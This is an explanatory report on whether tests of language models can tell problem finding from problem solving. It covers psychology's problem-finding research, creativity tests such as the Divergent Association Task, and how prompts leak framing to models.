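# Evaluating creative and conceptual work by language models: can tests tell finding a problem from solving one?

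## Originating a problem versus solving one: what is to be measured

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Systems built on them, such as ChatGPT, can now write software, prove theorems and draft research papers once someone has told them what to do. Deciding what to do is a separate task. Someone who asks for a proof has already chosen the theorem and how to state it, and knows what a finished proof would look like. In most tests of language models, the people who write the test make these choices, so a high score is good evidence that a model can solve problems but only weak evidence that it can choose them.

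Framing means choosing what question to ask, what terms to ask it in, and what would count as an answer. Execution means carrying out a task whose question and terms are already fixed. Psychologists have studied framing in people since the 1960s, calling it problem finding, and most of the difficulties they met also arise in studying machines.

### What counts as creative

Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, observes that by far the most common definition of creativity has two criteria, novelty and usefulness. Under this definition, neither a bridge made of butter, which would be useless, nor an ordinary steel bridge, which is not new, counts as creative. Simonton proposes surprise as a third criterion, modeled on the patent requirement that an invention not be obvious.

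Mel Rhodes's 1961 scheme, which Abdulla (2016) uses in *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding*, separates four aspects of creativity, namely the person (traits, habits, attitudes), the process (what happens while someone is thinking), the product, and the surroundings, which Rhodes calls "press". A personality questionnaire and a jury's verdict on a painting may both be called measures of creativity but have little to do with each other.

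The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three types of creativity by what happens to the ideas. According to the definitions quoted in *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, exploratory creativity searches a space of possibilities without changing the rules that define it, and transformational creativity changes or drops one of those rules. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives the famous move 37 by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as an example of exploratory creativity, and the invention of non-Euclidean geometry as an example of transformational creativity.

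Boden's types of creativity do not correspond to the distinction between framing a problem and solving it. AlphaGo's move was creative, but people had set the problem of winning at Go. Changing the rules of a conceptual space is closer to framing, because it changes what would count as an answer, but a scientist can also find an excellent new question without changing any of the field's rules.

### How much of the framing a brief supplies

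A task, such as a research brief in ecology, can provide more or less of the problem's framing. The amount it provides is its specification level.

| Level | The brief gives | Wording | Left for the solver to originate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only a field | Do a piece of research in ecology. | Topic, question, terms, standard for an answer, method |
| 1 | A topic | Study how city noise affects birdsong. | Question, terms, standard for an answer, method |
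| 2 | A problem | Great tits sing at a higher pitch in noisy cities than in quiet woods. Find out whether individual birds raise their pitch in noise. | Method |
| 3 | A problem and a method | As at level 2, and: record the same ringed birds at the same hour on weekdays and on quiet Sundays, and compare the lowest notes. | Nothing in the question or the design; the work itself remains |

Level 1 leaves the solver much more to work out than level 2 does. Given only the topic, a solver might ask about pitch, the hour at which birds start singing, or whether females still respond. Someone who settles on pitch must then see that the difference between city and wood has rival explanations. Each bird may adjust its song, or low-voiced birds may fail to hold a territory beside a road. The level 2 brief already supplies the question about pitch and the rival explanations. Level 3 removes the choice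 of method too, though the solver can still do a little framing. For example, a solver who notices that Sundays also bring more walkers into the park has begun to doubt what the comparison measures.

Earlier scales worked similarly. As Abdulla recounts, the psychologist Jacob Getzels listed ten kinds of problem situation, according to whether the problem exists yet, whether the solver or anyone else has identified it, and whether anyone knows a method for solving it. June Maker and colleagues later built a continuum that records separately what the presenter of a problem knows and what the solver knows. The presenter's knowledge matters for testing because an examiner who knows the answer to a level 2 problem can mark against a key, while a level 0 brief has no key.

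*AInstein* (2025) describes a level 2 test of language models. One model rewrites the abstract of a scientific paper as a problem statement, removing every trace of the solution. Other models then propose solutions and revise them through rounds of criticism. Success shows that a model can find a method for solving a problem that the paper's scientists had already found.

### The art students

The distinction between finding and solving a problem entered experimental psychology through a study at an art school. In 1964 Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi set up a studio at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago, where 31 advanced students, all men, came in one at a time. Each chose from 27 objects, including grapes, a gear shift and a velvet hat, arranged a still life and drew it. There was no time limit, according to the 1971 paper that Csikszentmihalyi reprinted in *The Systems Model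 of Creativity* (2014), but Sawyer gives a limit of one hour in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*.

The two psychologists placed problems on a line from presented to discovered. At the presented end, the problem, the method and the form of a good solution are all known, while at the discovered end the solver has to identify all three. A still life with free choice of objects sits somewhere near level 1, and the researchers expected some students to treat it as more open than others did. Before each student started drawing, an observer therefore noted how many objects the student handled, how unusual the chosen ones were, and how closely the student examined them. Moving an object from table to table scored low, while looking through the lens or folding the hat into new shapes scored high.

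Five established artists and critics then rated each drawing for originality, craftsmanship and overall aesthetic value, without knowing who had drawn it. A correlation (r) runs from −1, where one score falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, through 0, where there is no linear relation, to 1, where both rise together in a perfect straight line. Exploration before drawing correlated 0.54 with originality and 0.28 with craftsmanship, though in a sample of 31 the correlation with craftsmanship could easily be due to chance. We would expect this pattern if framing contributes something to a work that technical skill does not.

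The result is harder to interpret because the judges' ratings overlapped. Originality correlated 0.76 with craftsmanship and 0.90 with overall value, even though Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels had asked the judges to rate originality and craftsmanship independently of each other. When the researchers statistically controlled for the other two ratings, the correlation between early exploration and originality rose to 0.67. The same analysis gave a correlation of −0.50 between early exploration and overall value, which they suspected was mostly rater error. Controlling for ratings that overlap this much leaves little variation to analyze.

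The judges also disagreed. Reliability, which is how far repeated or independent measurements of the same thing agree, was only 0.31 for a single judge of originality and 0.69 for all five pooled. Validity is how far a score tracks the thing it is meant to measure. Researchers usually estimate a test's validity from its correlation with some outside measure. Reliable scores can still lack validity, since five judges could agree perfectly while rewarding neat shading instead of originality.

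The students' later careers offered a rough outside measure. Sawyer reports that the researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation, and that eight of the 11 who had shown the least problem finding had left art altogether. But careers depend on much else. Csikszentmihalyi recalls that women at the school outscored the men on the wider study's creativity tests, yet 18 years after graduation none of the women was known professionally or exhibiting, while at least half a dozen men were becoming established. That experience helped persuade him that creativity is partly a community's judgment of a work. He and Getzels also warned against concluding from the drawing study that touching many objects causes originality.

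### One ability or two?

Herbert Simon, the economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, thought this distinction was exaggerated. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), he argued that scientific work, including inventing new representations, appears to involve the same general processes as choosing a chess move or making a diagnosis. His programs had rediscovered scientific laws within minutes. Csikszentmihalyi replied that Simon had turned a discovered problem into a presented one, because the programs received both the relevant information and the method. In terms of the bird brief, the original scientists worked at level 0 or 1 and the programs at level 3.

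It matters who was right. If finding a problem is ordinary search over a larger space, systems that keep getting better at solving should also get better at finding, given room to search. If the two draw on different abilities, solving scores could rise for years and we would still learn little from them about finding. Csikszentmihalyi admitted in his 1988 reply that there was little hard evidence.

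Psychologists have since gathered more evidence, much of it on problem construction, the way people structure an ill-defined problem and work out its goals. In a typical study from 1998, which Abdulla summarises, Roni Reiter-Palmon, Michael Mumford and Victoria Threlfall gave 194 students an ambiguous situation and asked them to restate the problem in as many ways as they could. In another, students worked through items from a standard reasoning test and then invented a new one. Such tasks are easier to score than a drawing, but they require less framing because the experimenter supplies the situation or the type of puzzle. The results also conflicted, with a 1976 study that used a method similar to the art-school experiment's reporting a negative relation between formulating a problem and solving it.

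Abdulla, Paek and colleagues (2018), in *Problem Finding and Creativity*, pooled 40 studies from 1960 to 2015, with 6,649 participants ranging from children to adults. The average correlation between problem finding and creativity was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.32. The two measures therefore share about 5% of their variation (the square of the correlation). People who do well on problem-finding tests tend to do slightly better on creativity measures, but anyone using problem-finding scores to pick out creative individuals would often be wrong.

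Such a low correlation does not prove that finding and solving problems are separate abilities. One reason is that the correlation is between problem finding and creativity, which was measured in several ways. Of the 196 correlations in the dissertation behind the published paper, 97 came from problem-solving tasks that call for many ideas, 45 from tests of divergent thinking (producing many different answers to an open question), 35 from products and 19 from personality or attitude measures. Abdulla found averages between 0.20 and 0.25 for all four kinds, with no significant difference among them.

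Unreliable tests also lower the observed correlation. In the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If both tests had a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.37 would appear as 0.22.

The individual correlations also varied widely, from −0.50 to 0.99, and about 99% of that variation was beyond what chance would produce. One study supplied 40 of the 196 correlations. Leaving out the most extreme value lowers the average to 0.196.

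Some of that spread comes from the form of the test. In *Which Divergent Thinking Index Is More Associated With Problem Finding Ability?*, Abdulla Alabbasi, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2021) gave 90 sixth-graders a problem-finding test in which they listed as many problems as they could. Scores correlated between 0.55 and 0.76 with a test that asked for unusual uses of a spoon, a wheel and a toothbrush, but only between 0.14 and 0.31 with one that asked what abstract figures might represent. Listing problems and listing uses for a spoon are similar exercises, and a child who is quick with lists will do well on both. To show that finding and solving problems are separate abilities, researchers would need several different finding tests whose scores correlate with one another, several solving tests whose scores do the same, and clearly weaker correlations between the two groups. The meta-analysis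 was not designed to provide this evidence.

### Language models as subjects

Research on problem finding by machines is new. In *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*, Sabbah and Li (2025) found plenty of work on artificial intelligence in problem solving but very little on the role of language models in problem finding.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, picking one, and repeating the process. The text a user supplies is called the prompt, and the bird brief could serve as one at any of its levels. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how often the model picks less likely candidates. The program divides each candidate's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. If there are only two candidates and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring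 one is picked 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. One answer from a model is therefore a single sample from the many it might have given.

Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, using example answers, human preferences and automatic rewards. It changes which answers a model is likely to give, so two models with the same initial training can answer an open question quite differently.

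A text embedding turns a passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that passages with related meanings end up pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two such vectors **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The cosine of the angle between two texts' vectors is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers often use one minus the cosine as the semantic distance between the texts. This distance does not measure the quality of either text.

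An early result suggests that fluent language models are not necessarily good at finding research questions. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a pilot in astronomy that generated research questions as of past cut-off dates and checked what later science did with them. Prompting a language model alone did not reliably find good questions. At every cut-off, a pipeline that searched a structured record of published claims without using a language model found questions that later work took up. The pilot covered only one prompting strategy, one model family and one field, so it is weak evidence of what language models can do in principle.

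### Why a finished product is hard to read

Suppose a language model receives the level 1 brief, on city noise and birdsong, and returns an excellent paper. The paper may owe its quality mainly to the question or mainly to the analysis. A reader forms a single impression of the whole, much as the Chicago judges did when their marks for originality and craftsmanship rose and fell together. A weak paper is just as ambiguous, since poor execution can hide a good question.

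Evaluators can hold the model fixed and vary the specification level, to measure how much quality drops as the brief specifies less. They can also have one party carry out another's ideas. Both approaches assume that a problem stays the same when one party hands it to another, which is only roughly true. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) reports tests of eight language models on problems restated in other terms, with the same reasoning instructions each time. A restatement could lead to a solution that a model missed under the original wording, while an ill-suited one could make performance worse. Some of what looks like skill in execution is therefore due to whoever worded the problem, even at level 2, where the framing is supposedly finished.

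## Deciding whether a standard creativity test will do

Before designing new tasks, an evaluator can try the creativity tests that psychologists already give to people. These take minutes, and several need no human raters. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) ran four such tests on 55 models for about $150. How useful the scores are depends on what they predict.

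### How the tests work

In the Alternative Uses test, people list as many uses as they can for an everyday object such as a brick, usually within a time limit. Scorers count the answers (fluency) and the categories they fall into (flexibility), then rate how detailed (elaboration) and how uncommon (originality) the answers are. In *Creativity and Cognitive Skills among Millennials*, for example, participants had six minutes to think of unusual uses for a pen, and three raters marked the originality of each answer from 1 to 5. Programs can now do this rating too.

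The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking are a broader set of open-ended exercises, such as imagining the consequences of an improbable event or completing an unfinished drawing (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026, *Beyond Divergent Creativity*). Human raters score the responses. Researchers who test language models rarely use the whole set. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) lists two published comparisons of people and models that used Torrance material, and each included only one task.

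Both of these tests measure divergent thinking, whereas the Remote Associates Test measures convergent thinking. People see three words and look for a fourth that goes with all of them. For "widow", "bite" and "monkey", the answer is "spider". Each item has one correct answer, so graders need only an answer key.

The Divergent Association Task, or DAT, is newer. People name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a program measures the semantic distance between them. In *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (2021), Olson, Nahas and colleagues gave it to 8,914 people. "Cat" and "dog" are close together, while "cat" and "thimble" are further apart. The program usually takes the first seven valid words and computes

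DAT = 100 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(**w**ᵢ, **w**ⱼ)), summed over all i ≠ j

where n is the number of words scored and **w**ᵢ is the vector for word i. Seven words make 21 pairs, and the sum counts each pair twice, which is why the formula divides by n(n − 1). If the average cosine similarity is 0.2, the score is 80. The standard vectors come from GloVe, an embedding that its makers built from counts of which words occur near each other.

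Nakajima and colleagues object that the DAT rewards novelty and ignores usefulness, which they call appropriateness. In their conditional version, the ten words must also relate to a cue. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's words included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". The DAT formula gives the novelty score, and the average similarity between the words and the cue gives the appropriateness score. A model's novelty counts only if its words are reliably closer to the cues than random nouns are. This requirement is easy to meet, and every model in their study met it.

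Association chains work differently again. In the Parallel Association Chain Evaluation, a model receives a seed word such as "rock", names three associated words, and extends each pair into a chain of 20 words in which every new word should follow only from the one before. One chain runs from "rock" through "pebble", "beach" and "sand" to "hourglass" and "time". For each word after the first, a program averages the distance to all earlier words in the chain, then averages those averages:

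score = 1 / (L − 1) × Σᵢ [ 1 / (i − 1) × Σⱼ (1 − cos(**w**ᵢ, **w**ⱼ)) ], for i from 2 to L and j from 1 to i − 1

where L is the length of the chain. A chain that keeps circling around rocks scores low, and one that drifts steadily away scores high.

All six tests supply the task, including what to produce and what makes an answer good, so they are at about level 2 on the scale of specification levels. Association chains also prescribe the procedure, which puts them closer to level 3. Alternative Uses allows endless answers, but the examiner has already chosen to ask about a brick. A high score on any of these tests is therefore evidence of skill in carrying out an open-ended task, but at best indirect evidence of skill in framing one.

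### How models compare with people

Early comparisons favored the models. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, found that GPT-4 outscored 151 people on Alternative Uses, on the DAT and on a task about the consequences of unlikely events. A later review, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners in Creative Thinking Research*, treats these differences as upper bounds. The tests are older than the models, so the training data may have included examples of them. GPT-4 also produced long lists of answers, which the researchers cut to match the number each person gave.

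The largest comparison is *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), which compared 100,000 people's scores on the Divergent Association Task (DAT) with those of 500 answers from each model. GPT-4 beat the human average, and GeminiPro was statistically indistinguishable from it. The researchers then added other models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several beat the average person, but none exceeded the average of the top half of people. In creative writing, human haikus and film synopses covered more semantic distance than those by the three models tested.

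The comparison with the top half slightly favors people over the models. Each person contributed one answer, and the researchers chose the top half by the scores of those answers, so people who happened to do well that day were more likely to be included. But each model's average included its bad answers as well as its good ones.

Newer models have surpassed that result. Schapiro and colleagues report average DAT scores of 91.7 for GPT-5.4 and 91.2 for Claude Opus 4.6, using the same GloVe vectors. The human average in their comparison is 78.4, with a standard deviation of 6.4, so both models score about two standard deviations above it, which few people do.

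Larger models do not always score higher, though. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 26,585 people, whose average score was 80.9. Scores rose with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but the gains shrank. The fitted curve peaks at roughly 100 billion parameters and then declines, but the decline may not be real. The curve is a parabola, which is symmetrical, so a steep rise among the smallest models can force a fall among the largest. The sizes of the closed models are also estimates.

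Claims about trends over time are fragile too. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, tested 14 models in February and March 2025 and found no improvement over the previous 18 to 24 months. GPT-4o averaged 77.3 on the DAT, below the 84.6 that Hubert and colleagues had found for GPT-4 in 2023. But Schapiro and colleagues obtained 84.5 for GPT-4o with a different prompt and different temperature settings. The two GPT-4o scores differ by more than the standard deviation among people.

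Haase and colleagues also found that just naming the test in the prompt raised the models' average from the 53rd to the 60th percentile of human scores. Individual answers ranged from below the 1st percentile to above the 99th. An evaluator therefore learns very little about a model by running the DAT once with one prompt.

On the Alternative Uses test, all 14 models beat the average person, but only 3 of 1,061 responses reached the top 10% of human scores. Domanti and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared GPT-4o with 81 psychology students. The model's originality scores clustered around the students' average, and few were very low or very high.

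A more basic problem is that uncreative procedures can beat both people and models on the DAT. Nakajima and colleagues drew nouns at random from WordNet, a large database of English words. When they scored the lists with Sentence-BERT, an embedding less sensitive to rare words than GloVe, no family of models beat the random lists at any temperature.

Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple greedy algorithm that starts with a random noun from a list of about 42,000 and repeatedly adds the noun least similar, on average, to those already chosen. Over 120 runs it averaged 94.1, against 81.1 for the models and 78.4 for people. The human score is based on GloVe alone, while the other two are averaged across three embeddings, so the gap between the algorithm and people is approximate.

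Despite these results, the DAT can still be useful for people, who cannot easily pick nouns at random from a dictionary or calculate cosines in their heads. A language model, however, might score well by memorizing a list of distant words, learning something like the greedy algorithm, or drawing on a general ability to connect remote ideas. We should expect a high score to carry over to other creative work only in the last case.

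### What a high score predicts in models

Schapiro and colleagues compared creativity test scores with results on seven benchmarks to find out whether performance carries over. They used the DAT, its conditional version, association chains and Remote Associates, but not Alternative Uses or the Torrance tests. The benchmarks cover creative writing, variety across repeated answers, combining unrelated concepts, and scientific ideas.

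They judged each test by its validity and its specificity. Validity here is the correlation between test scores and benchmark scores, which can be high simply because more capable models do better on both. Specificity is the correlation that remains after accounting for general capability, measured by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. To calculate it, they fitted a line predicting each model's benchmark score from its exam accuracy, then correlated test scores with the difference between the actual and predicted benchmark scores. Association chains, for example, had looked promising because they correlated about 0.74 with a creative writing benchmark, but they also correlated about 0.66 with general capability.

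In the table, the first number in each pair is validity and the second is specificity. Bold numbers are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Benchmark | What it scores | Correlation with general capability | DAT | Conditional DAT | Association chains | Remote Associates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Creative writing, by users' votes | 0.87 | **0.49** / **0.39** | 0.00 / 0.01 | **0.71** / **0.41** | **0.62** / 0.15 |
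| EQ-Bench | Creative writing, by a model judge | 0.77 | **0.76** / **0.53** | 0.04 / 0.01 | **0.71** / 0.30 | **0.44** / 0.08 |
| Mazur | Stories with required elements, by model judges | 0.47 | **0.61** / **0.68** | 0.29 / 0.39 | **0.76** / **0.52** | **0.51** / 0.28 |
| Hivemind | Variety across repeated answers | −0.59 | 0.30 / −0.01 | 0.25 / 0.31 | −0.05 / 0.07 | −0.24 / −0.12 |
| NoveltyBench | Variety and quality across repeated answers | −0.32 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.10 / 0.17 | −0.02 / −0.01 |
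| Kombine | Linking and blending unrelated concepts | 0.61 | **0.69** / 0.32 | −0.06 / −0.26 | **0.70** / 0.22 | **0.58** / 0.14 |
| LiveIdeaBench | Research ideas from a keyword, by model judges | 0.18 | 0.23 / 0.20 | 0.05 / −0.04 | **0.44** / 0.28 | 0.23 / 0.07 |

Scores on the Remote Associates Test predict how well a model does at creative writing, but almost entirely because capable models do well at both. Once the researchers controlled for general capability, none of the test's correlations was significant. An evaluator who already has a model's exam results gains little from running the test.

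The DAT did best, with significant validity and specificity on all three writing benchmarks. That result depends partly on the scoring, since the figures in the table average three embeddings. With GloVe alone, the standard choice, the DAT's specificity was significant only on the Mazur benchmark. Also, five of the table's 28 specificity values were significant, all of them in creative writing, and at a 5% threshold we would expect one or two to look significant by chance.

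The conditional version of the DAT did not significantly predict any outcome, which counts against the argument that adding appropriateness makes the test a better measure of creativity. Nakajima and colleagues found that smaller models tended to produce more novel words on the conditional task, while larger ones stayed closer to the cue. If that pattern is general, a high conditional score may partly reflect looser adherence to the cue, and it isn't clear that this would help with writing a story.

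### Why a test cannot have everything

Validity and specificity limit each other. Let R be the correlation between a benchmark and general capability, v a test's validity on that benchmark, and s its specificity. Schapiro and colleagues prove that

|s| ≤ v√(1 − R²) + |R|√(1 − v²)

Chatbot Arena's creative writing scores have a correlation of 0.87 with general capability. For a perfectly valid test, v is 1 and the second term is zero, which leaves √(1 − 0.87²), or about 0.49.

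This is because a perfectly valid test spaces the models out exactly as the benchmark does, so it correlates just as strongly with capability. Capability accounts for 0.87², or about 76%, of the variation in the benchmark. Specificity can reflect only the remaining 24%, so its correlation is at most the square root of 0.24, or about 0.49.

For an imperfect test, the argument also uses a third correlation, a, between the test and capability. If a test follows the benchmark closely and the benchmark follows capability closely, the test must follow capability to some extent. More precisely, the determinant of the correlation matrix cannot be negative, so a cannot be lower than vR − √((1 − R²)(1 − v²)). Specificity equals (v − aR) / √(1 − R²), so when R is positive, specificity is highest when a is lowest. Substituting the lowest possible value of a gives the bound.

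At the opposite extreme, a test that measured only the part of the Arena scores that capability does not explain would have a specificity of 1 but a validity of only 0.49. An evaluator should therefore look for high validity to find out which model will write better stories, or high specificity to find out what an ordinary exam misses.

The bound does not explain the tests' poor results. With a validity of 0.62 on Chatbot Arena, Remote Associates could have had a specificity of up to about 0.99, but it had 0.15. A better reason for caution is that wide knowledge may itself make a model more creative. If so, controlling for capability removes some of the creativity that the evaluator wanted to measure.

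### Scientific ideas

LiveIdeaBench, the benchmark closest to problem finding, gives a model a single keyword and has it propose a research idea, which is about level 1. Association chains were the only test with significant validity on this benchmark, and no test had significant specificity.

Only 20 to 22 models had all the scores needed for the specificity analysis, and Schapiro and colleagues calculate that it could reliably detect only correlations of at least 0.56 to 0.58. It could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.3 or 0.4, which would be respectable for a test that takes a minute. They reply that the same tests correlated strongly with creative writing in samples of similar size, so any relationship with scientific ideas is probably weaker. This inference is reasonable, but it does not show that the tests are useless for this purpose.

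An earlier version of the paper, *Assessing the Creativity of Large Language Models* (May 2026), introduced the Divergent Remote Association Test, which combined divergent and convergent thinking. The paper described it as the only creativity test that significantly predicted models' ability to generate scientific ideas. The current version does not repeat this claim in its abstract or main results. The May version also called the conditional DAT the best predictor of divergent thinking, while the current one finds that no test significantly predicts variety across answers. The May abstract is therefore not a good enough reason to choose the Divergent Remote Association Test.

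### One good answer or many different ones

The DAT fails to predict variety across answers. Although it consists of naming words that differ, it compares words within one answer, whereas Hivemind and NoveltyBench measure repetition across answers. Schapiro and colleagues distinguish point creativity, the ability to give one answer that links distant ideas, from distributional creativity, the ability to give different answers when asked the same thing repeatedly.

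A model can score well on the DAT while repeating the same words across its answers. GPT-5.4 had the highest score of the 55 models, yet it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers at temperature 1 and in all 40 at temperature 2. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked fifth, used "justice" in every answer at all three temperatures tested. Cohere's Command R+ ranked 14th but used 351 different words out of a possible 400 at temperature 1, compared with 98 for GPT-5.4.

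Post-training may be part of the cause. The researchers compared five models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The average DAT score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the average number of different words across 40 answers fell from 296 to 97. The rise in score is uncertain with only five pairs, and one model's score fell. Variety fell in all five models, and by much more than the scores rose.

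Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had noticed the same repetition in older models. GPT-4-turbo used "ocean" in more than 90% of its answers, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. But the human answers came from thousands of different people, while the GPT-4-turbo answers came from one model with no memory of its previous answers. A single person who forgot each attempt might repeat favorite words too.

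Whether repetition matters depends on the use. A researcher who wants one unexpected connection may not care that the model would offer it to everyone. But if a thousand researchers ask the same model what to study next, they may get only a handful of different suggestions, even if the model has a high DAT score.

### What the scores predict in people

Even for people, the evidence that these tests predict creative success is modest. The correlations below mainly show that one short test agrees somewhat with another. The case for the DAT rests largely on its correlation with Alternative Uses, which Schapiro and colleagues put at 0.32 to 0.51. They also cite correlations of 0.43 to 0.49 between Alternative Uses and forward flow, the measure for people on which association chains are based. *Spontaneous associative thought may facilitate scene-gist memory via implicit scene-labeling* reports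 a lower correlation, 0.26.

The link between Alternative Uses scores and real accomplishments is even weaker. Schapiro and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which scores correlated about 0.17 and 0.22 with self-reported creative achievement, which means they account for about 3% to 5% of the variation in it. If both measures follow a bell curve, a person in the top half on the test has about a 56% chance of being in the top half for achievement, compared with 50% for someone picked at random.

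## Setting tasks in which the model must supply the problem

The standard tests all give the model a problem. To test directly how well a model frames problems, an evaluator has to write a brief that doesn't state one and check that nothing else in the prompt supplies it.

### Writing the brief

A model that receives only a level 0 or level 1 brief, such as "Study how city noise affects birdsong", may reply with a general essay, so the evaluator has to ask for a framing, meaning a question, the reasons for asking it, and what would count as an answer. *FirstResearch* (2026) uses a fuller format, in which the system also records the assumptions behind each question and the observation that would refute its hypothesis. These additions make a framing easier to judge, but a model that must name a refuting observation will tend to choose questions that come with a hypothesis.

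It helps to have the model state its question before it does any other work. According to *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), models often skip formulating the problem. On loosely structured problems, successful reasoning began by picking out the relevant features, but models usually started building a solution right away.

Most systems called AI scientists are given more than a field to start with. *SGHA* (Gharat and Komiyama, 2026) lists the starting points of earlier systems, including a research question with a literature survey, a code template written by a person, a scientist's stated goal, a chosen core paper, and a broad topic. Even a code template limits what the system can vary and measure.

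*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that is given much less to start from. People set the area in one or two sentences (societal problems that open data can help explain), and the agent writes its own candidate questions and picks one. The researchers report every run, which is useful because a person who picks the best of several outputs makes part of the choice that the test is supposed to measure. The agent still follows a written procedure meant to prevent certain bad questions, such as those whose answer follows from the definitions, so the people who wrote it supplied part of the standard for a good question.

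*AInstein*, the level 2 test described earlier, does the reverse by keeping the problem and removing the solution. A model checks that each problem statement is faithful to the original problem and doesn't hint at the published solution. These two aims can conflict. For example, the question in the level 2 bird brief is whether individual birds raise their pitch in noise, which already suggests recording the same bird in noise and in quiet.

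*AInstein* tests how well models solve problems, not how well they find them, because it takes its problems from 1,214 machine-learning papers. The models found feasible and complete solutions more than 70% of the time, according to a language model acting as judge, but matched the published solution less than 19% of the time. In a separate blind comparison, 20 researchers judged whether the model's solution or the published one better solved the problem. When they had a preference, they chose the model's 73.5% of the time.

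### How framing leaks into a prompt

An evaluator can write a level 1 brief and then give away much of the framing in the surrounding text. The table shows how this could happen with the brief on city noise and birdsong.

| Added to the brief | Example | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| An example | "A good question would be whether blackbirds sing earlier near airports." | The form of the question, and timing as a subject |
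| A rubric | "We reward questions that separate rival explanations." | The standard for an answer, and the hint that rival explanations exist |
| A named method | "You can play recorded noise to wild birds." | A preference for questions that this method can answer |
| A request for novelty | "Be as novel as you can." | A reason to prefer unusual questions to important ones |
| Retrieved papers | Five papers on pitch in great tits | The species, the feature of song, and the gaps that the papers mention |

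In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) had GPT-5 models pose research problems in differential geometry. Their prompt defined a good problem by three qualities (insight, links between fields, and simplicity) and illustrated each with a famous case, such as the Riemann hypothesis. A second model checked every problem against the same definition and returned criticism for the first to act on. They also supplied 200 research directions, such as constructing new minimal surfaces "via gluing methods". That direction supplies a topic and a method but no question, so it doesn't fit any single level on the scale. For a prompt like this, the evaluator should list separately whether it supplies the topic, the question, the terms, the standard for an answer and the method.

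The models produced 665 problems. Chen and Jiang report that many were unknown to experts and worth studying, but they call the problems "not so exciting" and note that none resembled the Poincaré conjecture. A better prompt might help, as they suggest, but each added instruction would move more of the framing from the model to the people writing the prompt.

Retrieved papers can give away part of the problem, which is easier to overlook because they look like background reading. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), each test starts from a research question that people had asked. The models receive the influential papers behind it and are told to extract gaps and turn them into exactly five questions. Someone has already decided which papers to read together, and this can be a large part of finding a question.

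Even when a system searches the literature automatically, its designers can decide in advance what a gap in the literature looks like. Gharat and Komiyama's system selected 1,250 papers in five areas of machine learning and found 15 families of research problems by looking for patterns its designers had set, such as a method that relies on an assumption alongside evidence that it fails when a related condition changes.

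### Testing for a leak

Suppose a prompt contains the level 1 brief, three papers, and an example question about pitch. To test whether the example gives the model some of the framing, the evaluator can sample 50 questions with the example in the prompt and 50 without it. Someone who doesn't know which prompt produced each question then sorts them by subject. If 40 of the first 50 are about pitch but only 15 of the second 50 are, the example is supplying much of the framing.

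For smaller differences, a permutation test shows whether chance could plausibly explain them. The evaluator shuffles the "with" and "without" labels thousands of times, recalculates the difference each time, and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the observed one.

Removing one element at a time can miss a leak. If the example and the papers both point to pitch, deleting either leaves the other in place, and the model's questions may hardly change. The evaluator should therefore also start from the bare brief and add one element at a time. The evaluator could also replace the pitch example with one about the hour of singing and see whether the model's questions shift to that topic. This keeps the prompt's length and layout about the same.

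The evaluator should avoid rewording the rest of the brief during these tests, because restating a problem can change how well a model solves it. *Same Task, Different Statement* covers three ways of restating a problem: splitting it into clearer parts, recasting it as a more suitable kind of task, and removing incidental detail. If an evaluator tidies the wording while removing an example, either change could affect the result.

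The procedure used to generate ideas can greatly change a model's score, and even which of two models ranks higher. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, ran two models on the same 40 keywords from LiveIdeaBench using five such procedures. GPT-5.4's average originality, on a scale from 1 to 10, ranged from 4.69 with the procedure from a system called The AI Scientist to 7.16 with an agent that used retrieved papers. GPT-5.4 beat GLM-5.2 by 6.38 to 5.60 with the benchmark's own prompt, but lost by 4.69 to 5.66 with The AI Scientist's procedure.

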